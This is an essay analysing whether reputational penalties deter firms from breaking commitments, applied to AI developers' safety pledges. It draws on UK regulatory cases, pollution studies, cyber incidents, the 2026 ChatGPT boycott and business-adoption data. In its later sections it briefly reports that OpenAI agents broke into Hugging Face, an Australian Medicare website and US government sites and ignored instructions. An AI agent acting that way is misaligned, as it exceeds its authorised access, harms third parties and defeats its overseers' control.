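Armour and colleagues compared misconduct that harmed a firm's customers or investors with misconduct that harmed third parties, meaning people who neither buy from the firm nor invest in it. Britain suited the comparison because its regulators normally kept investigations secret until they had finished, then published the finding and the penalty together, so investors learned almost everything on one day.

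The researchers started with 341 cases between January 2001 and January 2011 and kept the 83 that involved listed companies or their subsidiaries. They cut these to 40 by dropping cases in which news had leaked, the amount of compensation was unknown, the company had changed hands or other news had appeared at the same time. The table shows the averages as percentages of each firm's market value.

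| | Customers or investors harmed (26 cases) | Third parties harmed (14 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in share value over three days | −2.62% | +0.24% |
| Fine | 0.13% | 0.19% |
| Compensation | 0.18% | none |
| Change left after subtracting both payments | −2.31% | +0.43% |

The small gains in the right-hand column are statistically indistinguishable from zero. Across all 40 cases, the reputational penalty averaged 1.41 percent of a firm's value. That is around nine times the average fine, and about five times the fine and compensation combined.

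The regulators took third-party harm seriously, imposing larger fines for it relative to the firms' size. Half of those cases were failures to report transactions properly. Another four were breaches of anti-money-laundering rules, the closest parallel to a skipped safety test. A bank that neglects money-laundering checks makes it easier for criminals to use its services, which endangers the public but does not harm its ordinary customers. The regulator fined Abbey National companies £2.32 million for this in 2003 and Bank of Scotland £1.25 million a month later.

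There are only fourteen cases, and their results vary so widely that an average loss of about 2 percent is still compatible with the data. But the difference between the two groups was statistically significant, and it had the same direction when Armour and colleagues put most of the excluded cases back. In that larger sample of 80, the loss for harm to customers and investors shrank to 1.3 percent, while the change for third-party harm stayed close to zero.

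### Pollution and a voluntary code

Failing to report a transaction is an obscure offense, and investors may not have cared about it. Pollution is a better test because its victims are easier to see and the press takes an interest. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that firms accused of breaking environmental laws lost a significant amount of market value. But the losses were about as large as the legal penalties, and firms with larger legal penalties lost more. They concluded that firms were punished mostly through legal penalties rather than through damage to their reputations.

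These details come from the asset manager Mirova's summary of the paper, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*. The sample contained 478 violations between 1980 and 2000. Share values fell by an average of 1.69 percent when the press first reported an allegation and by 1.58 percent when it reported formal charges. In cases where the researchers knew the penalties, the average fine or damage award was $13.2 million and the average cost of cleanup or legal compliance was $93.6 million. After they excluded cases that first became public at settlement, about a fifth of the loss in share value was left to attribute to reputation, and they could not distinguish that amount from zero.

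The sample ends in 2000, and public attitudes might have changed the result since then. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis on the original data and then on more recent cases. Share prices fell less in the newer cases, and the average reputational penalty was again insignificant. Flammer (2013) studied US companies from 1980 to 2009 and found that their share prices fell significantly on news that they had behaved irresponsibly toward the environment, and rose on news of responsible behavior. Those falls are compatible with the other results, because expected fines and cleanup costs alone can lower a share price.

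These firms had broken laws. AI safety pledges have more in common with Responsible Care, a code of conduct that the US chemical industry adopted after the 1984 Bhopal gas leak damaged its reputation. The industry's main trade association required its members to commit to the code but did not punish those who ignored it. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies. Members did not improve faster than the rest, and there was evidence that they improved more slowly. Firms that polluted more than others in their line of business were also more likely to join.

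King and Lenox measured what firms did, not what happened to firms that broke the code. Still, if customers or investors had punished members for failing to keep their commitments, members should have had a stronger reason than other firms to clean up. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) later reached a more favorable result, finding that the program reduced accidents at members' plants. An accident can destroy a company's own plant and injure its workers, whereas most of the harm from routine emissions falls on neighbors. A code without sanctions may therefore work better when what it asks of firms is partly in their own interest.

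### Cyber incidents and the problem of chance

Theft of customers' data should bring a reputational penalty if the contrast between customers and third parties is right. For years, event studies seemed to show that cyber incidents in general reduced firms' value. Maréchal, Celeny and colleagues, in *Reassessing the market impact of cyber incidents*, tested this on 167 incidents at 73 listed North American firms between 2012 and 2022. (An earlier version, *Prioritizing Investments in Cybersecurity* (Celeny, Maréchal and colleagues, 2024), reports the same main results and is not separate evidence.)

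The average loss over three days was 0.7 to 0.9 percent, depending on the method, which agrees with earlier work. To judge whether chance could explain such a loss, researchers divide it by its standard error, which measures how much the average would vary between samples. The result is called a t-statistic, and by convention it is significant if its size is about 2 or more. Maréchal and colleagues obtained t-statistics of 1.9 to 2.6 with ordinary standard errors, but none of the averages was significant after they corrected the standard errors for two sources of bias.

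The first bias arises because share prices swing more than usual on days with important news. A test based on normal swings will count some of this extra noise as an effect. The correction divides each abnormal return by the share's usual volatility, then measures how widely these scaled returns vary among firms on the event days.

The other bias arises because shares in similar companies move together. Many of the firms in the sample were technology companies, so their returns contained less independent information than the number of firms suggests. The test that corrects for both biases is

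t = (A × √n) ÷ (d × √(1 + (n − 1) × r))

where A is the average scaled abnormal return, n is the number of firms, d is the spread of the scaled returns on event days and r is the average correlation between the parts of the firms' returns that the model leaves unexplained. This correlation was only 0.012. But for the 48 firms with complete data, the last term is √(1 + 47 × 0.012), or 1.25, which makes the standard error 25 percent larger. Among the 126 incidents at these firms, the size of the t-statistic fell from 2.4 to 1.8 after a correction for correlation, and to 1.0 after the correction for both biases.

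The correction does not reduce the estimated loss of 0.8 percent, but it shows that a loss of that size could easily be due to chance. This does not mean that cyber incidents cost nothing. The estimate also includes repairs, legal costs and any ransom, which the researchers did not subtract, so the reputational loss must be smaller than 0.8 percent.

Data breaches were the exception, costing firms an average of 1.3 percent, or $1.9 billion per incident. The loss was significant at the 10 percent level with one method and at 5 percent with another. Ransomware and other kinds of attack had no significant effect. This fits the idea that firms lose value when they harm their customers, but Maréchal and colleagues tested eleven types of incident. Even if none had any effect, the chance that at least one of eleven independent tests would appear significant at the 10 percent level is about 69 percent.

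Earlier research makes chance a less likely explanation. Among the studies that Maréchal and colleagues review, Campbell and colleagues (2003) found significant losses only when a security breach exposed confidential data. Lending and colleagues (2018) found that banks lost deposits after data breaches and that other firms lost sales. A reputational penalty should arise through this kind of lost business. The penalty for exposing customers' data is therefore probably real, though much smaller than the penalty for accounting fraud.

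### What to expect for AI developers

If AI developers are like these firms, they should lose more when they harm their own customers than when they expose the public to a risk. Some customers would probably leave a developer that leaked private conversations or whose coding agent destroyed a client's files, but few would leave one that skipped a test for whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon. Most of the alleged breaches since 2024, including the late reports on Google's models and the safeguards missing from GPT-5.3-Codex, concern risks to the public.

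Even the reputational penalty for harming customers may be too small to deter a developer from breaking a safety pledge. The hypothetical developer that stood to gain $2 billion from an early release would be deterred only if it feared losing 4 percent of its future profit. British firms that harmed customers or investors suffered an average reputational penalty of 2.3 percent, and those that harmed third parties suffered no measurable penalty. Polluters also had to pay fines and cleanup costs, but California's fines for breaking a safety framework are so small that they would hardly matter to a leading AI developer.

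The evidence behind the British penalties was also stronger than the evidence against most AI developers. A regulator had investigated and established misconduct. Investors and customers have less reason to react to disputed claims by journalists, former employees and campaign groups, so AI developers may lose less.

AI developers might also lose more than the comparison suggests, mainly because some customers chose a developer for its safety pledge. Few customers choose a bank for its money-laundering controls, but a business may well have picked Anthropic partly for its promise to pause. A developer that breaks such a promise gives these customers less than it promised them, even if other people bear the danger.

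Customers might also treat a broken safety pledge as a sign of how the company will treat them, since a company that conceals test results from the public may also be careless with a client's data. This is plausible, but investors could have drawn the same conclusion about banks with poor controls on money laundering, and there is no sign in those banks' share prices that they did.

The distinction between customers and the public is also not always clear. A serious enough AI accident would harm a developer's customers, investors and employees along with everyone else. They all have reason to want pledges kept, but little selfish reason to leave a developer that breaks one. A customer who switches to a rival could still be harmed by an accident involving the first company's models, and one customer's departure hardly changes what that company does.

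The comparison may be weakest for employees. An event study combines every expected loss into one figure, and the firms in these samples were mostly manufacturers, banks and technology companies that could replace the average worker. A leading AI developer depends on a small number of researchers whom rivals would gladly hire, and many of them took the job because they worry about harm to the public. These researchers do business with the firm by selling it their labor, but they may leave over a risk to strangers that its customers would ignore.

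## Consumers: boycotts, uninstalls and continued growth

The largest consumer reaction against an AI developer so far began on the last weekend of February 2026, after OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon. Hours earlier, Anthropic had lost its Pentagon contract for insisting on limits. Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at several times the usual rate, and Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States. By November, ChatGPT had about 300 million more weekly users than before the boycott.

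### The Pentagon contract

Claude was already approved for use on classified military systems when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded the right to use it for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision. *Anthropic's Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Hegseth threatened to end the contract and label the company a national security risk, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still rejected the terms. On Friday, February 27, President Trump ordered federal agencies to phase out Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. Later that day OpenAI reached its own deal, although Altman had earlier supported Anthropic's stand.

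OpenAI argued that it had won the same limits and better ways to enforce them. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines": no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons and no high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI would run the models in the cloud with its own safety filters and keep its own staff involved. But the contract it quoted allowed "all lawful purposes", the phrase Anthropic had rejected, and barred only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information. These terms offered little reassurance to people who distrusted the government's reading of the law.

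By Monday the two sides had agreed on new wording that rules out intentional surveillance of Americans inside the country, including through commercially purchased personal data. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services. The words "intentionally" and "deliberate" still leave room to argue about information the government collects by accident. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) linked the change to the backlash and reported that nobody had formally signed the new language. Altman conceded that OpenAI should not have rushed the announcement, which "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness*.

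The amendment is the clearest sign that OpenAI took the backlash seriously. The company made the change within three days, before it could have known how many customers it would lose.

### The first week

The most detailed figures come from Sensor Tower, a firm that estimates app usage. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295 percent on Saturday, February 28, from the day before. The average daily change over the previous 30 days had been 9 percent. That average must combine sharp rises and falls, because a steady rise of 9 percent a day would multiply uninstalls thirteenfold in a month. From Saturday to Tuesday, uninstalls averaged three times their earlier level, and they were still rising on Tuesday.

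IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Users Revolt* (2026) wrongly described the 9 percent baseline as the app's "average daily churn", the share of users who leave each day. At that rate, ChatGPT would have been losing almost half its users every week.

Downloads in the US had been growing by an average of 2 percent a day. They jumped 14 percent on Friday, then fell 13 percent on Saturday and another 5 percent on Sunday. Saturday's fall only brought them back to about Thursday's level (1.14 × 0.87 = 0.99), and on Sunday they were roughly 6 percent below it.

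One-star reviews in Apple's App Store rose 775 percent on Saturday and doubled on Sunday. Lee also reports more than 5,000 on Monday, 480 percent more than on Sunday. These figures imply about 860 reviews on Sunday, 430 on Saturday and only 50 or so on Friday. The 775 percent rise, the most widely quoted figure, was therefore an increase of fewer than 400 reviews, and the number rose far more on Monday.

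Claude's US downloads rose 37 percent on Friday and 51 percent on Saturday, when it took first place in the US App Store. On Monday it passed ChatGPT in US downloads across all phones for the first time. In-app subscription revenue rose by about a quarter on each of the first two days. But Claude had already been climbing the rankings for weeks. It ranked 124th in late January and 42nd before Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which mocked OpenAI's plan to put ads in ChatGPT, and had stayed in the top ten since they aired, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez. The dispute probably explains the last few places of that climb and much of the sudden rise in downloads.

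Daily US users of the ChatGPT app fell 13 percent on Saturday and 5 percent on Sunday. Part of this was probably the usual weekend dip, since Lee puts the decline from the previous week at only 2 percent. US visits to ChatGPT's website fell 17 percent from a week earlier, but the dates given are a Sunday and a Monday.

A 295 percent rise in uninstalls can leave the number of users almost unchanged because very few people delete an app on an ordinary day. Sensor Tower did not publish the daily count, so this example uses invented numbers. An app has 100 million users, and on a normal day 100,000 people delete it and 300,000 install it. If deletions rise 295 percent to 395,000 and installations fall 13 percent to 261,000, the app loses 134,000 users that day, or 0.13 percent. If deletions stayed at triple the normal rate for four days, the extra deletions would total 800,000, or 0.8 percent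 of users. Over a year, they would total 73 million.

Uninstalls are also an imperfect measure of how many users left. People who delete the app can still use the website or reinstall the app later, and deleting it does not by itself cancel a subscription. But people who used only the website could quit without being counted.

### How QuitGPT counted its participants

The campaign QuitGPT organized much of the boycott. On March 5, IBTimes UK reported that the campaign claimed 1.5 million supporters, while FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* put the claim at 2.5 million. The larger figure counted people who had canceled a subscription, promised to stop using ChatGPT or shared news of their boycott on social media. TechRounder traced it to a banner on QuitGPT's website, where the campaign said it had estimated the number from site sign-ups, social media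 shares and app usage data.

This method could count someone more than once, for signing, posting and deleting the app, and could include people who had never used ChatGPT. Other writers then counted the participants as lost customers. The essay *Raving Against the Machine* says the movement got over four million people to cancel their subscriptions. That would be a serious loss for OpenAI, which had just over 50 million consumer subscribers and 900 million weekly users just before the boycott, according to its *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). The campaign's count cannot support the claim. Even if all 2.5 million earlier participants had been weekly users who left for good, they would have made up less than 0.3 percent of OpenAI's weekly users.

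### From March to November

Uninstalls stayed high through March and then fell back. They were up 413 percent from a year earlier in March and 132 percent in April, according to Sensor Tower data reported in *ChatGPT downloads are slowing* (Bonifield, 2026).

These figures overstate the change in people's behavior, because far more people had the app in 2026 than in 2025. In April, uninstalls were 2.32 times as high as a year earlier and monthly users were 1.78 times as high, so a typical user was about 30 percent more likely to delete the app. Bonifield gives no user growth figure for March, but if growth was between January's 168 percent and April's 78 percent, a typical user that month was two to three times as likely to delete the app as in March 2025. Both calculations assume that the uninstall and user numbers cover the same countries. If they do, most of the extra uninstalling was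 over within two months.

At least part of the fall in ChatGPT's annual user growth, from 168 percent in January 2026 to 78 percent in April, comes from the comparison with 2025. For every 100 users in January 2025, ChatGPT had 268 in January 2026. If it still had at least 268 in April 2026, growth of 78 percent means it had at least 150 in April 2025. Its user base had therefore grown by half or more between January and April 2025, which would have lowered the later growth rate with or without a boycott.

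OpenAI also had problems that began before the Pentagon deal. It missed its target of one billion weekly users by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026). PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* attributes slower growth in the autumn of 2025 to competition and to users' dislike of the GPT-5 model. ChatGPT's share of the chatbot app market fell from 69.1 percent in January 2025 to 45.3 percent a year later, according to estimates by the data firm Apptopia that Fortune (2026) published three weeks before the boycott.

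ChatGPT kept growing and passed one billion monthly app users in May, Sensor Tower estimated. Varghese (2026) reports in *ChatGPT app hits 1 billion monthly active users in record time* that this was 62 percent more than a year earlier. Claude had 56 million, an increase of about 640 percent. ChatGPT had gained around 380 million monthly users in a year, and Claude fewer than 50 million.

OpenAI's own figures count people who use ChatGPT in a given week, on any device. The company reported "more than 900 million" on February 27 and again on March 31, when it announced a new funding round (OpenAI, 2026). Both figures are minimums, so the total could have risen or fallen by tens of millions during the month of the boycott. Palazzolo and Woo reported in *OpenAI's ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target* that the total was just short of one billion in late July.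 OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) claimed a "collective" 1.2 billion weekly users in September. That could include people who use only OpenAI's other products, but Sacra, a research firm, quotes an OpenAI executive who gave the same number for ChatGPT alone on November 2.

ChatGPT's weekly users grew by about 11 percent in the five months after the boycott and about 20 percent in the next three. A boycott with a moderate effect could explain the slow growth in spring, but so could competition, which had been slowing ChatGPT's growth since the previous autumn. If the boycott reduced growth, the effect did not last.

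### What users were punishing

The Pentagon deal did not breach OpenAI's safety framework, since OpenAI had not skipped a promised test or released a model without required safeguards. Altman came closest to breaking a promise when he supported Anthropic's position and, shortly afterwards, signed a contract that Anthropic had turned down. This led some users to accuse OpenAI of opportunism.

Many boycotters also had political reasons that predated the contract. An earlier version of QuitGPT's website said the campaign wanted to send a signal to "ICE enablers" and make chief executives think twice about working with Trump. It did not mention a Pentagon deal because there was none yet. TechRadar's *The 'QuitGPT' movement is targeting ChatGPT with a boycott* reported that ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency, was using a tool built on an OpenAI model to screen résumés. Axios' *Claude dethrones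 ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* noted that others objected to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a political group supporting Trump. The uninstall figures don't distinguish between these motives.

Anthropic gained users in the same month it dropped its promise to pause development. If consumers had been rewarding developers for keeping strict safety pledges, dropping the promise should have counted against Claude. Most new users had probably never heard of the change. Those who had may reasonably have cared more about a refusal that cost Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million than about the wording of a policy on future models.

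The boycott partly fits the pattern among British financial firms, which lost value when they harmed customers but not when they harmed other people. Domestic surveillance could harm ChatGPT's American users directly, and OpenAI's amendment dealt only with surveillance, leaving the weapons clause unchanged. But users also protested about autonomous weapons and immigration enforcement, which mostly threaten other people. Consumers seem able to react to harm to others when they already have strong feelings about the issue, as few people do about a missing model card.

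This boycott was also unusually easy to join. The president attacked one company on the same day that its main rival took its place, so the choice between them was simple and widely reported. The competing app was free to download. Most accusations about safety pledges come with neither a clear choice nor that much publicity.

### Scandals without a boycott

Other controversies can be compared with the Pentagon deal, though only loosely, since the available figures measure different things.

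| Episode | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro released without a model card, March 2025 | Monthly Gemini app users | 350 million (March 2025) | More than 450 million (July 2025) |
| Grok's sexualized images, January 2026 | Grok's share of US use of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok | 14% (December 2025) | 17.8% (January 2026) |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, February 2026 | Weekly ChatGPT users | More than 900 million (February 27) | More than 900 million (March 31) |
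| Agent incidents, July–October 2026 | Weekly ChatGPT users | Almost 1 billion (late July) | 1.2 billion (November 2) |

Grok is the most striking case because its popularity rose during the scandal. The shares in the table are Apptopia estimates from Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026). Reuters' figures for the three chatbots add up to 100 percent, so they appear to exclude all others. Kantrowitz (2026) reports that, on a broader measure, Grok had 15.2 percent of daily US users of chatbot apps in January 2026, up from 1.6 percent a year earlier, and that its downloads surged just as news of the undressed images broke. Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month* (2026) estimates that Grok entered the App Store's ten most downloaded apps for the first time that month.

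An analyst interviewed by Reuters attributed Grok's growth mainly to promotion on X, the social network with the same owner. The image feature may also have attracted people. Downloads fell from more than 20 million in January to 8.3 million in April, after X had limited some of Grok's functions to paying users, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report summarized by Social Media Today. Downloads peaked while the images were in the news, when disgust should have reduced them, and declined once the feature was harder to use. The users doing the harm were getting something they wanted, and the people harmed were mostly the subjects of the photographs.

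xAI may still have lost users indirectly because of the scandal, since it restricted the feature under pressure from the public and regulators. The novelty wearing off could also explain some of the decline. SpaceX, which bought xAI in February, later reported about 117 million monthly Grok users in a filing, according to Social Media Today.

Google's omission of a model card changed nothing that users could see in the Gemini app, and it had no visible effect on the app's growth. Gemini had 350 million monthly users in March 2025, when the complaint began, according to court documents cited in 9to5Google's *Gemini app hits 650+ million monthly users as Google/YouTube reports 300M subscribers* (2025). Google reported more than 450 million by July in its *Q2 earnings call* and 950 million a year later in its *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026). A new image tool gave people an obvious reason to try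 the app, and 9to5Google reports that it brought in 23 million of them in September 2025.

These totals are too infrequent to rule out a small or brief reaction, and they don't show how many people left. The same limits apply to the agent incidents. ChatGPT grew quickly between July and November 2026, while OpenAI was disclosing that its agents had broken into other companies' systems and ignored instructions, but there are no daily uninstall figures for that period to compare with Lee's for February. New users drawn by GPT-6 Astra, released in September, could also have hidden a loss. The available figures rule out a mass departure, but not the possibility that a few million people quit over the incidents.

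### Why worried people keep using chatbots

Americans are using AI more but remain uneasy about it. eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* (2026) cites Pew Research Center findings from March 2026. Half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. Thirty-one percent said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, up from 22 percent in February 2024.

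The worried and the frequent users may be largely different people, since the two groups add up to only 81 percent of adults. The survey question was also about AI in general, so the results are weak evidence of how many people would leave a developer that broke a promise.

Habit makes it harder for people who object to a developer's conduct to leave. Someone who opens the same app several times a day does not compare developers each time, and joining a boycott means resisting that routine long after the news coverage has ended. Leaving can also mean giving up stored conversations and a chatbot that has learned the user's preferences. TechRadar contrasts this with giving up a brand of drink or shoes, which is much easier to replace. The inconvenience grows with use, so the people whose departure would hurt a developer most may find it hardest to leave. Anthropic had recently made switching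 easier by letting new users import such memories into Claude, which Lee suggests may have contributed to its rise in subscription revenue.

A developer loses less money when a user who leaves wasn't paying. In February 2026, about one in eighteen of ChatGPT's weekly users paid for a consumer subscription. The Next Web's *ChatGPT hits 1 billion monthly users faster than any app before it* points out that the rest cost OpenAI money to serve. Losing one of them could therefore save the company money in the short run. Advertising is starting to give OpenAI a direct financial reason to keep free users. By the end of March, its trial of ads had reached an annualized revenue of more than $100 million.

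Subscriber counts are no longer a simple measure of loyalty either. According to internal projections reported by The Information and cited by Futurism, OpenAI expected its $20-a-month subscribers to fall by about 80 percent during 2026, to nine million, and 112 million people to sign up for an $8 plan. Boycotters who canceled the $20 plan would be hard to distinguish from customers who chose the cheaper one.

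Many people also use more than one chatbot. Varghese reports that US ChatGPT users who installed Claude in the first quarter of 2026 spent only 5 percent less time on ChatGPT a month later than they had on average over the previous eight months. This group includes people who installed Claude before the Pentagon dispute or for unrelated reasons, so committed boycotters may have cut back much more. But the small average decline suggests that most people who tried Claude used it alongside ChatGPT instead of replacing ChatGPT. A person who opens both apps every week counts as a full user of each, even if they have moved most of their work to Claude.

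## Business and government customers: what made them switch

Businesses have more reason than consumers to check a developer's record before buying. They may connect a model to their own files and systems, and many have lawyers and security staff who could read a safety framework. In 2026 Anthropic overtook OpenAI among American businesses, but the products, their prices and the mood among software engineers explain the change better than safety pledges do. The most prominent customer to drop a developer in a dispute over safety was the US government, which dropped Anthropic for refusing to remove limits.

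### How a firm chooses an AI supplier

A firm usually compares performance first, by letting a few employees try competing models on their own work. Software engineers have the most influence because they use the most AI. In *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026), Kharazian reported that engineering teams accounted for 72 percent of October's AI spending among purchases with a known department. The figure comes from the records of Ramp, a company that provides corporate cards and bill-payment software.

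Price matters more as use grows, because developers charge heavy users by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. Uber's technology chief announced in the spring that the company had already spent its 2026 AI budget, according to Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*. Some firms won't pay extra even for a better model. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* called Anthropic's Fable 5 the best-performing model on the market, but Fable 5 cost about twice as much as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and made up only 6 percent of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic in the model's first month.

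Before connecting a supplier to internal systems, a large firm normally has its security staff check how the supplier stores data, controls access and reports intrusions. Lawyers then negotiate the data terms, such as how long the supplier may keep what employees type. A developer can lose business over these terms. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market*, reports that strict data-storage requirements, along with price, held back Fable, and that Anthropic drew criticism for telling users it would keep their data for 30 days.

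A long contract delays a customer from leaving, but most AI customers can leave fairly easily. In January 2026, about 4 percent of each company's business customers canceled per month, according to Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month*. At that rate, 39 percent would cancel within a year. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) also notes that changing AI models is much easier than replacing the software that runs a firm's payroll or sales records.

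A broken safety pledge could affect this process at several points. Security staff might treat it as a sign that the supplier's other assurances are unreliable. Lawyers could write the pledge into the contract and make a breach grounds for termination. The marketing department might worry about the firm's own reputation. EMARKETER's *OpenAI turmoil raises reputational stakes for brands* argued in March 2026 that public anger at an AI supplier could spread to companies that use its tools, though it gave no example of a brand harmed this way.

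But a security review mainly covers the customer's own data, so a developer could skip a test for biological-weapons risk and still pass a bank's review. The agent incidents are more relevant to such a review, because an agent that ignores instructions at a developer's offices might also ignore them inside a customer's network.

### What the Ramp AI Index counts

The most useful record of business customers is the Ramp AI Index, a monthly estimate of the share of American firms on Ramp's platform that pay for AI. Ramp (2026) identifies purchases from card payments, bank transfers and invoices. A firm counts as a developer's customer if it paid that developer anything that month.

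The index misses employees who use free tools or personal accounts, and it undercounts Google because many firms get Gemini bundled with their office software. It also omits large corporations that manage expenses through other systems, such as American Express, and Kitson notes that technology companies make up a large share of the sample. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* reports OpenAI's objection that its biggest corporate deals are "not engagements where customers pay with a credit card". The objection is only partly right. Most of the money Ramp tracks moves through invoices, though the companies that sign the largest contracts may not use Ramp at all.

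Adoption share also counts a small shop the same as a bank. Kharazian estimates that 1 percent of businesses supply 80 percent of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic earn from firms. If a tenth of a developer's other customers left, and their spending was average for that group, its adoption share would fall by about a tenth but its business revenue by only 2 percent. Losing a handful of heavy users could reduce revenue more, but would barely change the index.

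Comparisons over time also need care because both the sample and the method have changed. The sample contained more than 50,000 businesses in May 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic finally beat OpenAI in business AI adoption* (2026). It had passed 70,000 a month later, when Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) introduced a new method for identifying payments to OpenAI and Anthropic. It now exceeds 85,000. The table gives April's shares under both methods. The revised April figures come from subtracting the monthly changes Ramp published for May.

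| Month in 2026 | Method | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Original | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April | Original | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| April | Revised | 38.5% | 39.6% |
| July | Revised | 43.5% | 39.7% |
| October | Revised | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Under the revised method, OpenAI gained 0.1 points between April and July. The gain looks like more than seven points if April's original figure is compared with July's. The revised figures also put OpenAI still slightly ahead in April, when headlines reported that Anthropic had taken the lead. Anthropic passed it in May.

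Other datasets give different dates for the crossover. Okta, which manages logins for companies, found that Anthropic overtook OpenAI in March. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026), which analyzes card payments, shows Anthropic retaking the lead in July, so OpenAI must have been ahead in June. All the datasets show Anthropic catching up in 2026, but none is enough to tie the crossover to a particular week's news.

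Many firms pay both companies. In January, 16 percent of all businesses on Ramp did, up from 8 percent a year earlier. By May, 52 percent of the firms that used either company used both, according to Ramp. If that figure describes April's customers under the original method, about 23 percent of all businesses used both. In October, at least 28.6 percent must have paid both, because the two companies' shares add up to 85.4 percent and only 56.8 percent of businesses paid for any AI. A firm that pays both and loses confidence in one can send more of its work to the other without canceling anything, and it will still be counted as a customer of both.

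### Before and after the Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's share was rising quickly months before OpenAI signed its Pentagon contract on February 27. It rose 2.1 points to 14.3 percent in October 2025, according to Ramp's *AI business adoption re-accelerates, led by Anthropic*. OpenAI's share fell by a point the following month, according to Ramp's *Business AI adoption flatlines*. In January, Anthropic gained another 2.8 points.

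At that stage, customers were mostly adding Anthropic while keeping OpenAI. About 79 percent of Anthropic's customers also paid OpenAI, and the two companies lost customers at nearly the same rate. Ramp reasoned that OpenAI's cancellation rate would have been higher if businesses had been leaving it for Anthropic.

Anthropic gained a record 4.9 points in February, while OpenAI lost 1.5. In Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?*, Kharazian noted that Anthropic charged more for a coding product about as good as OpenAI's and still could not meet demand. Kharazian suggested that the company had become "cool", partly because of the backlash over the Pentagon deal. But that deal came on the last Friday of the month, so nearly all of February's gain must have happened before anyone could react to it.

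March, the first full month after the deal, is a better test. Anthropic gained 6.3 points, its largest monthly increase, which fits the idea that the dispute helped. But Ramp's *What drives AI adoption?* put OpenAI's share at 35.2 percent, close to its February level, so businesses did not leave OpenAI in noticeable numbers that month. Anthropic's monthly gain had also grown more from January to February (by 2.1 points) than from February to March (by 1.4).

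OpenAI's share fell 2.9 points in April, and some of that could be a delayed reaction by firms that had to wait for a contract to end. Some customers had clearly begun to switch by then. If the overlap figure of 52 percent applies to April, the share of businesses paying only OpenAI fell from about 20 percent in January to 10 percent in April. According to Ramp, 43 percent of Anthropic's customers had come from another AI supplier. But the size of OpenAI's drop is uncertain, because the original method missed many of its customers and the revision added more than seven points to its April share.

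### After the agent incidents

OpenAI halted the development of its models in July, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. Its adoption share among businesses rose by 0.2 percentage points that month and, on the first published figures, by 0.1 in August, although it should have fallen if businesses were punishing the company. Ramp's reports, including *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), had recorded declines of 0.1 points in both May and June. Ramp later lowered the August share from 39.8 percent, the figure in *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2*, to 39.5 percent, a revision larger than any of these monthly changes.

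In late August, Kitson reported that OpenAI was growing faster than Anthropic in the third quarter, and that Kharazian linked this to developers' interest in OpenAI's latest products. Ramp's adoption shares only partly support this. Anthropic's lead widened from 2.9 points in June to 4 points in August, then narrowed to 3.2 in September, when OpenAI gained 1.1 points and released GPT-6 Astra. Over the whole quarter, OpenAI gained 1.1 points and Anthropic gained 1.4. OpenAI had started growing again after the worst safety incident in its history to that point, but it still trailed Anthropic.

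More news came in the last week of September, when Australia's government revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a website of Medicare, its public health insurance scheme. On September 25 OpenAI disclosed that agents had also acted in unexpected ways on US government sites, and within hours it paused the training of its latest models, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). In October OpenAI's adoption share stayed at 40.6 percent, while Anthropic's rose 1.1 percentage points.

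The stall in October could be a small penalty, but it could just as easily be the result of competition. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, grew the fastest that month, gaining 2.2 percentage points to reach 6.3 percent. Kharazian attributes its growth to a good coding product and a popular agent. Businesses avoiding OpenAI because of its safety record would probably not have chosen the company behind the Grok image scandal.

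Ramp also tracks token purchases by firms that use one of its cost-management products. This smaller sample does not represent all Ramp customers, but it can show when firms shift work between suppliers. Between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23, OpenAI's share of token spending fell from 44.2 to 35.1 percent, while Anthropic's rose from 51.3 to 60.5 percent. The change looks like a sharp reaction to the September disclosures.

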